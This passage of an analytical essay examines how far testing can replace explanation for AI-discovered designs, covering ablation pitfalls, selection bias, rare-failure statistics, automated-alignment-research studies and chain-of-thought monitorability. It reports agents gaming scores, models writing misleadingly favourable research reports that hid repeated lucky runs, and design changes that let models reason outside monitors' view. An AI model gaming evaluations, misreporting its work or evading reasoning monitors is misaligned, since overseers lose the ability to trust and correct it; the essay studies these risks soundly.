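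These cases are not a representative sample, because researchers spend years explaining the tricks that everyone uses, while a trick that fails in one laboratory often leaves no record. Narang and colleagues note that the proposals people adopt tend to be those that reliably help on a wide variety of tasks. Looking only at adopted tricks therefore makes trying an unexplained one seem safer than it was. The evidence on side effects is biased in a different way, because popular tricks get far more scrutiny. Somebody eventually notices their faults, but a similar fault in an obscure trick may never be found.

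The systems in these cases were also much weaker than today's. The leak spoiled the training of some image and speech networks, and the GRPO bias wasted computing power and led people to misread a graph. Researchers had time to find and fix both problems. A similar fault in a model that works for days with little supervision could do much more damage before anyone understood it.

To estimate a fair base rate, researchers would have to start with every trick proposed in some period, or a random sample of them, including abandoned ones. Zhao and colleagues say their selection was neither complete nor random. Researchers would also have to record the inventors' explanations at the start, so that nobody could quietly improve them later. Other groups would then test each trick in their own code, at several sizes and with repeated runs. Repetition matters because, with 19 useless modifications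 and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one will appear to work.

The tests would also have to cover more than the training score. One of Zhao and colleagues' modifications made text prediction only 2.4% worse but lowered the average test score by 16 percentage points. Researchers would need to keep checking for side effects after people moved a trick to a new task, because batch normalization began to leak information after such a move.

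Ruling out rare dangers would take a large sample. If a check of all 51 of the 2021 variants found no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 5.7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would require checking 299 tricks without finding any. Companies that search with agents could collect such a sample fairly easily, because agents can log every attempt, including the failures. Outsiders could use it only if the companies published those logs, which is unlikely given their secrecy about new designs.

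## What ablations and tests can show without an explanation

Shazeer could not explain SwiGLU, but he learned from his comparisons which parts of it to keep. Supporters of the parity view think such evidence is enough for any design. Whether they are right depends on what engineers can and cannot learn by removing parts of a design, repeating experiments and testing the design in new conditions.

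### Removing one part at a time

If an ablation changes only one component and the result shifts by more than chance would produce, that component caused the difference. Engineers can establish this without a theory of how it works, so an ablation is the natural substitute for an explanation of why the component helps.

But the result holds only for the network in which they ran the experiment, because components can overlap. Take two parts, A and B, and these invented losses, where lower is better:

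| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| With A | 2.95 | 2.94 |

Removing either part from the full network costs only 0.01. An engineer who tested them one at a time might decide that neither matters much and drop both, which would cost 0.06. If the parts worked independently, having both would bring the loss down to 2.90. The overlap is the difference between that figure and the real one:

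$$L_{\text{both}} - (L_A + L_B - L_{\text{neither}}) = 2.94 - 2.90 = 0.04$$

Parts can also depend on each other. If A and B did nothing alone but together cut the loss from 3.00 to 2.94, removing either would raise the loss by 0.06. Their contributions would then seem to add up to 0.12, twice the real gain.

Overlap can hide a fault in the same way. If either of two changes is enough to make a model misbehave, removing only one will not fix it, and an engineer who removes each in turn may wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. The only complete solution is to test every combination, which takes 1,024 versions for ten parts and more than a million for twenty. Testing twenty parts singly and in pairs takes only 210 ablations, but would miss any effect that depends on three or more parts together.

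The result of an ablation also depends on what engineers put in place of the part they remove. In Shazeer's experiments, replacing ReLU with Swish made the older layer slightly worse, but adding Swish to a gated layer that had no activation function improved it. Both measurements are sound, but neither shows how useful Swish is in general.

### Luck in a single run

Two networks with the same design rarely get exactly the same score, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. If an engineer trains each version only once, any difference in score may be due to this randomness. Searches for designs vary even more from run to run, because an early lucky find affects everything the agents try afterwards.

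Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had agents design programs for logic puzzles in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. They tested whether it was better to judge candidate programs by one fixed rule or by a changing combination of many rules, and compared the searches by the largest puzzles the resulting programs could usually solve. One fixed-rule search reached puzzles with 2,560 variables, but a repeat with the same settings reached only 640. The search that used the combination reached 1,280. If only one fixed-rule search had been run, the comparison would have favored either the fixed rule or the combination, depending on which search it was.

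Too few runs can also hide a real effect. Suppose a new layer makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. With one run of each version and the usual 5% significance threshold, engineers would detect the harm only about one time in nine. They would need 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A report that a small test found no significant side effects is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

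### The best of many attempts

A search makes luck more of a problem because it keeps the highest score. Suppose that an agent tries *N* designs that are all equally good, with a true quality *q*, and that noise with standard deviation σ affects each score. The expected score of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = q + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c* depends only on the number of attempts, if the noise follows the usual bell curve:

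| Designs tried | Expected exaggeration of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

If the noise is half a percentage point, the best of 10,000 equally good designs will look almost two points better than it is. An ordinary significance test would make this look like a clear success, because such a test is valid only if the engineer chose the design before seeing its score.

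Real candidates differ in quality, so a search usually finds something better than average. If the true differences between designs have a standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the true differences between designs are about as large as the noise, half of the measured lead is real, but only a tenth is real when the noise is three times as large as the differences.

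Retesting the winning design with new random numbers and new test questions removes the exaggeration in its score, no matter how many designs the agent tried. It also takes little work, because engineers need to retest only the few designs they might use.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Comparing scores, however carefully, can't reveal a failure that never occurs during testing. If a model completes *n* random trials without a failure, engineers can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand such trials, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without one. Even at one failure per million conversations, a model that held 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day.

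Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the same difficulty another way. Suppose that someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults were rarer still, each causing an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

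Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs good reasons for it before testing begins. An explanation of how the design works could be one reason. A good track record could be another, but it builds confidence slowly. If a method of building programs has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes in a row give only 90%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, simple designs and small changes to trusted products, and concluded that all this evidence combined would still fall short of the most demanding requirements. Understanding a design can therefore reduce the need for impossible amounts of testing, but cannot eliminate that need.

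Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their paper, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. But they point out that more testing shifts the doubt to the test itself, including whether the program that marks each result is reliable. If an automated judge catches only half of a model's failures, engineers need twice as many trials to support the same claim. Published tests can contain mistakes too. After a detailed audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming ability, were broken.

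An AI company could run three million short conversations fairly easily. But three million tasks that each took an agent a week would require more than 57,000 years of agent time, even if many copies worked in parallel. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model that could detect tests could pass every trial and misbehave afterwards.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

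Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors shows how much testing can show about an AI-found method, and where it can mislead. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, imitates that situation with a teacher model of half a billion parameters and a student model of 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The best of four published methods that people tuned recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels, while the best method found by AI agents recovered 0.97.

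Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. A fixed workflow also held them back, because when they planned their own work, they would first test an idea's main assumption in a small experiment.

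The agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search, which removed most of the components that did nothing. Their methods became more complicated early on, but later the scores kept rising while the complexity stayed about the same. A long search therefore does not have to accumulate useless parts. But the agents were checking whether each part raised the score, and a part that does can still have an unwanted side effect.

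The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. The agents never saw the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same test that produced the final figure. Some also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these, and they disqualified the results they caught.

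They then tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming tasks not used in the search, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved in programming. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

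Wen and colleagues could explain that failure. The runner-up relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for programming than for mathematics. An engineer who knew this could have measured the accuracy of those guesses first and predicted the failure. This partial explanation of the benefit is far from a theory, but it would have been useful because it identified a condition that the method needed.

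The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the small models. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong about different kinds of example and corrects the labels to match. It bases these estimates on the larger model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak in the production data to help. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might succeed. One trial of one method is little evidence about AI-found methods in general, but it was enough to stop anyone from adopting this one because of its earlier score.

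### Ideas that people may stop understanding

Wen and colleagues could still follow what their agents had invented, and understanding and checking the methods took them much less time than inventing them would have. A few ideas struck them as alien, though at least one is simple enough to describe in a sentence. It kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student model already grouped similar texts.

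They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Agents might then produce methods that work but that nobody can readily check, and science would become a search for higher scores without understanding. They suggest *legibility training*, which means training agents to produce work that people can follow, but they do not say how to do it. It would be safer to reward explanations that help people predict the results of experiments they have not yet seen than to take the obvious approach of rewarding explanations that people find clear. A clear explanation can be wrong, as the one for batch normalization was.

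Engineers encountered an alien design as early as 1996, when Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program that imitated evolution to design an electronic circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how the program rearranged the connections on a chip and scored each candidate by measuring how the real chip behaved. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, the regular signal that normally keeps digital circuits in step. It succeeded after thousands of generations, using a block of only 100 of the chip's cells.

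Thompson ablated the circuit by fixing cells at a constant value. Fixing many of them made no difference, but some cells mattered even though no wire led from them to the working part of the circuit. An engineer relying on the wiring diagram, which was complete in the ordinary sense, would have deleted these cells as useless. Ablation showed which cells to keep without explaining why they mattered.

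The circuit also depended on physical quirks of the chip on which it had evolved, so it might not work on another chip of the same model. More tests on the original chip would not have revealed this, but one test on a second chip could have. People could discover the problem without understanding the circuit, but they had to think of changing the chip.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic's follow-up used much stricter tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and revealing private information. Five agents at a time worked on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to retrain a small model of 2 to 7 billion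 parameters.

The agents had to improve the model on three to five sets of test questions at once. For each set, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two sets and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not score well by neglecting one set. This mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents train against only one set, the resulting method did not work elsewhere.

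Chen and colleagues also withheld a set of questions that the agents never saw or knew about. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on these questions. The researchers then used the withheld scores to choose among the leading methods, so the scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen ones. To test those independently, they used Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds long conversations with a model to try to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used to develop them.

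According to Anthropic, the methods covered between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The agents usually needed less than a day of searching to beat proposals from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards.

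The study had its own legibility requirement. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, why it was trying it, and how to reproduce it. The agent could not change the paper once it knew the result. A Claude model compared the paper with the code and rejected any method whose code did something materially different. The agent therefore had to describe its method and give a reason for trying it, but did not have to explain correctly why it helped. The requirement cannot have slowed the agents much, since they produced 1,601 methods. Most were easy to recognise. For example, 98% of the methods for stopping models from telling users what they want to hear were versions of one published technique. The weakness is that Claude models both wrote and checked the papers, so they could share a blind spot.

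Chen and colleagues were more cautious about ablations of the research system itself. They ran each version only once and call the results suggestive. One score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could not read one another's results, and another fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the initial survey of published research was removed.

### Testing on a real successor

In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on Petri's tests for the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model.

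That is a remarkable result for so little data, but it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's usual training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, and the comparison uses the same score, so some of the 65% may come from selection. Anthropic's training also has to prevent many kinds of misbehaviour besides these ten.

The tests left other effects unmeasured. In the main study, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but a method could have damaged some other ability unnoticed. They had no tests for very rare misbehaviour, or for kinds too new for anyone to have written a test. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers commonly use to make models more capable. These gaps matter more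 for a method meant to improve safety than for a layer meant to save computing power, because a safety method that wears off could leave people trusting a model they should not.

### Misleading reports and abandoned ideas

In both Anthropic studies, agents had a clear score to improve. Agents have done worse when they had to make a real discovery or decide what counted as a good answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and accounting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

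Both models wrote reports that made their work look better than it was. They had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by luck, despite acknowledging in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models described their new mechanisms in detail, although these contributed little, and barely credited the earlier work they had drawn on. Both methods might have passed a rule that required only a plausible written explanation. Epoch AI exposed the problem by checking what the models had run and how much each change contributed.

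The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) made nearly the opposite mistake. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and several thousand dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but reviewers from the original research teams scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

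The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human teams, but abandoned them after tests too small to show whether the ideas would work. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this a huge leap. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The experiments were too weak to support the conclusions, and when automated reviewers pointed this out, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments.

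Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The results will also soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even so, both studies suggest that a company should not let the agent that invented a design decide when the testing is finished. Agents can report too favourably, and they can also stop too early. An agent that does so could declare a design free of side effects after a test that had little chance of finding any.

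### How far better testing can go

Supporters of testing can reply that more testing revealed most of these faults, often without anyone explaining the design. They can also point to good results from Zhang and colleagues, who, after their search, tested their leading program on new puzzles, including some larger than any in the original search. On the largest, it typically needed about 655,000 steps, while a carefully tuned version of the older program had solved fewer than half of the puzzles after 25 million, more than 38 times as many steps. A difference that large on new puzzles cannot plausibly be luck.

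Evidence from image classification is also reassuring about a whole field choosing designs by the same test. For years, researchers compared classifiers on the same pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they might have been selecting networks that suited only those pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this with new pictures collected in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the networks stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old pictures corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old ones was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

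The size of the tests helps explain why selection did so little harm. Researchers usually score ImageNet networks on 50,000 pictures. For a network that gets 75% right, the choice of pictures typically shifts the score by only about 0.2 percentage points, so even the best of 10,000 equally good networks would look less than one point too good. With 100 pictures, the typical shift would be more than 4 points, and the best network would look about 17 points too good. An agent that makes thousands of attempts on a small test therefore risks exaggerating its best result much more than the researchers who competed on ImageNet did.

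The study is less reassuring about safety. Engineers choosing between two layers need to know only which is better, and they could learn that from the old pictures. But someone deciding whether a model is safe enough usually needs to know how often it will fail. The drop in accuracy shows that the failure rate can be considerably higher on new examples, even when they come from the same sources and nobody has overfitted to the old ones.

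New examples can also share a weakness with the old ones. Wen and colleagues set aside harder mathematics and programming questions to catch their agents' shortcuts, but found that some shortcuts still worked because those questions contained the same patterns. They recommend testing AI-found methods on completely different data sets.

Engineers can often repeat a test to reduce noise. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about AI-found ways to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, scores each solution by averaging 200 runs, which makes the noise about 14 times smaller. Nobody could train a large language model 200 times, so engineers have to test at several smaller sizes and watch how the gain changes. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents search among networks with millions of parameters,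 then built larger versions of the best designs, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The search produced 14 architectures that consistently beat Meta's Llama 3.2 design at 1 billion parameters. That is encouraging, given how many human tricks failed to transfer, but the largest models in use are far bigger than the ones tested.

Test results also go out of date. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study by Owen Queen and James Zou, who rechecked 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker, often because they concerned flaws that newer models had overcome. A company that found a layer harmless in last year's model would therefore need to test it again in this year's.

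### Which explanations tests can replace

A company deciding whether to adopt a design does not need to know why it improves results if the gain holds on new data, in repeated runs and in trials at increasing size. An explanation would still save time by suggesting where the gain might disappear, as it did for the method that relied on the student's guesses. But the company can also find that out by testing the design where it intends to use it, which it should do even if it has an explanation.

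Tests cannot replace a description of the design, because engineers have to know what they changed before they can make a fair comparison. But they can use tests to check the description. If another team builds the design from the description alone and does not get the same gain, the description is missing something.

Side effects are harder to test for, but if engineers can name a possible harm and it happens often enough to measure, they can detect it without knowing how the design would cause it. An afternoon of trials may be enough to show that a new layer makes a model much more likely to deceive users. Tests are a poor substitute for an explanation when the harm is very rare, appears only after weeks of work, or is something nobody has thought to look for. They are also unreliable if the design changes how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

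Automated research could make these gaps harder to see. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work, because much safety research lacks clear criteria for success. More test results would not help if every test left out the same danger. Somebody has to understand the design well enough to work out which safeguards it could weaken, and check those safeguards directly.

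## Design changes that affect whether a model's reasoning can be read

Developers can read a model's plans only if the model writes them down, and how much it has to write depends partly on its architecture. A change that makes a model more accurate can therefore weaken one of the safeguards its developers rely on most. Engineers can estimate part of this side effect before training, which makes it a good test of the graded view.

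In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model's chain of thought has been especially valuable evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents involved in this year's hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the monitor was not running at the time (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

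Researchers measure monitorability by giving a monitor a model's reasoning and asking it questions whose answers they already know, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the share of cases that the monitor correctly flags by the share that it correctly passes. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and passes 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it passes none of the honest work.

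### Why a Transformer writes out long reasoning

A Transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, a list of numbers passes once through the layers, from bottom to top, and each layer builds on the output of the layer below. Attention also lets a layer use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. The top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only as the token that the model writes and then reads back in.

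A model can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel in a single pass, but only a limited number in sequence. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, and there are more steps than fit in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

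In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this limit. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, so a model that attempted one would have to do some of its planning in text, where a monitor could read it. They advise developers to consider how their decisions, including those about architecture, affect monitorability.

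The argument is weaker for harmful acts that take little thought. It also depends on how much a model can do in one pass, which can grow. Engineers need a way to measure this limit to judge whether a new design changes it.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Counting layers is too crude, because engineers can disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They break a network into a circuit of simple steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through a readable point. For the function *f* that a network computes between such points, the depth is

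$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P\ \text{in}\ C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through it. The size limit rules out a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but absurd. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a circuit they know and count its longest path. The true depth may be smaller than this count but cannot be larger.

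The simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers and adds up the results. The multiplications can all happen at once, so they count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

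| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Applying the same method to Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, gives

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15 and the depth is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, has a depth of 11,662.

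An engineer can use this count without knowing why a design works. SwiGLU, for example, multiplies two lists, which adds one step to the feed-forward layer. But Shazeer's narrower layer saves one step, because adding 2,048 numbers takes 11 steps and adding 3,072 takes 12. The two changes cancel out, so anyone could have worked out in 2020, with a few minutes' arithmetic, that SwiGLU gave the model no extra room for unwritten reasoning of this kind.

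Other designs make a much bigger difference. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is how many numbers represent each token, and *K* is the number of reasoning steps a model takes in hidden states instead of text. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
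| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | *K* · *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with a memory people cannot read | No limit set by *L*, *T* or *D* |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can run along the text as well as up through the layers. The depth of that path can then grow with the number of tokens, *T*, rather than with log *T*. When a text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, log *T* only doubles, but *T* grows a thousandfold. A model that reasons in hidden states feeds the output of its top layer back into the bottom one without producing a token in between. If Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 such steps, the depth of its unreadable path could reach about 4.5 million.

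Designs that improve performance don't always increase depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. Part of the gap probably has other causes, such as the mixture-of-experts model having only 28 layers. Still, two designs of this type were among the six that passed every test in Narang and colleagues' 2021 comparison, so developers can sometimes improve a model without making its reasoning harder to read.

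### A version for use before training

All these numbers depend on which points people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone who sees only the information at a certain point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. That works for a finished model, but a company deciding whether to train one needs an answer before training.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule that does not require a trained model. They worked on it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or pictures. Engineers must not then add new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw lists of numbers. The model must go on treating the output as ordinary text, and training must not adjust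 that output as though it were one more hidden layer. For a standard Transformer, the resulting depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where *d* is the width of the model, *S* is the length of the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the width raises this only to 9,000, but doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,200. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model reasoning in text that exceeded 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have mostly improved reasoning by letting models write more.

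The rule is designed to leave out the effects of later training on the text. Reinforcement learning could make a chain of thought garbled or uninformative without changing the depth. A low depth therefore shows that a model has limited room to reason without writing, but it doesn't show that the writing is clear or honest, so developers still have to test the finished model.

It also gives misleading figures for some designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is high because of some long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi K3's high figure more seriously. Some of its layers pass a hidden state along the text, which raises the figure, but only moderately, because the same result can be computed mostly in parallel. An engineer who saw only that the code ran recurrently would have overestimated the danger.

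### DiffusionGemma and the limits of counting

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position, which people cannot read directly.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's depth under two assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the depth is as much as 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is about three times too high for normal use.

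An ablation helped to decide between the two. At each position, the lists of numbers mix all the tokens the model is considering. Engels and colleagues removed the details of every token to which the model gave a probability below 3%, and its performance on programming, mathematics and science tests did not suffer. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at the same place or nearby in the final text. Most of what the model passed on therefore consisted of guesses about its answer that people can read.

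Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This may be partly because the tests were long enough that DiffusionGemma usually filled many blocks with reasoning, and it writes blocks one after another, like an ordinary model.

Within a block, the final text can leave out part of the reasoning. In one puzzle, the model had to continue a series of numbers but replace certain digits with a word. It sometimes wrote the digit first, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it with the word. A reader would have needed the earlier drafts to follow the calculation, so developers who use such a model should keep them.

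Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the hidden numbers much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model for a similar reason, and doubt that tools for interpreting hidden states will work as well on larger models. Both ratings are reasonable, but for different decisions. Before training, a company knows only what a design would allow, so it should use the high figure. Once it has evidence like that of Engels and colleagues, it can use the lower figure for that model.

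### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that *recurrent depth*, also called looping, had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would also make less of the model's thinking visible.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, to explain looping. The model has 22 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Every token goes through the full sequence of 22 twice, so the model does as much calculation as one with 44 blocks but stores only half as many block parameters. The Universal Transformer, which gave Narang and colleagues disappointing results in 2021, was an early version of the idea.

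Looping now looks more useful. *SMELT*, a September study that Raschka discusses, estimates that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. Another study he describes found that looping barely changed how many facts a model could store but made it better at multi-step mathematics. If so, the extra steps within a pass that improve the model's mathematics can also make its reasoning harder to read, because the model does not have to write them down.

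Running the whole stack twice doubles the opaque serial depth, but a small change to a looped model could increase it far more. Transformers keep a record of what they computed for earlier tokens, and Nanbeige keeps separate records for its two rounds. If the rounds shared one record, the first round on a new token could use results from the last round on the previous token. Unwritten reasoning could then continue from token to token, and depth would grow with the length of the text. Engineers might try some form of sharing simply to save memory. Nanbeige's developers did, but dropped it because the model performed worse. Describing a model only as a "looped Transformer" would not distinguish these designs.

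In response to the report, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim). In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that some experts feared a dangerous step towards models whose reasoning nobody could read.

OpenAI's own tests soon confirmed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model. Davies and Bearman also quote the system card's finding that the range of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

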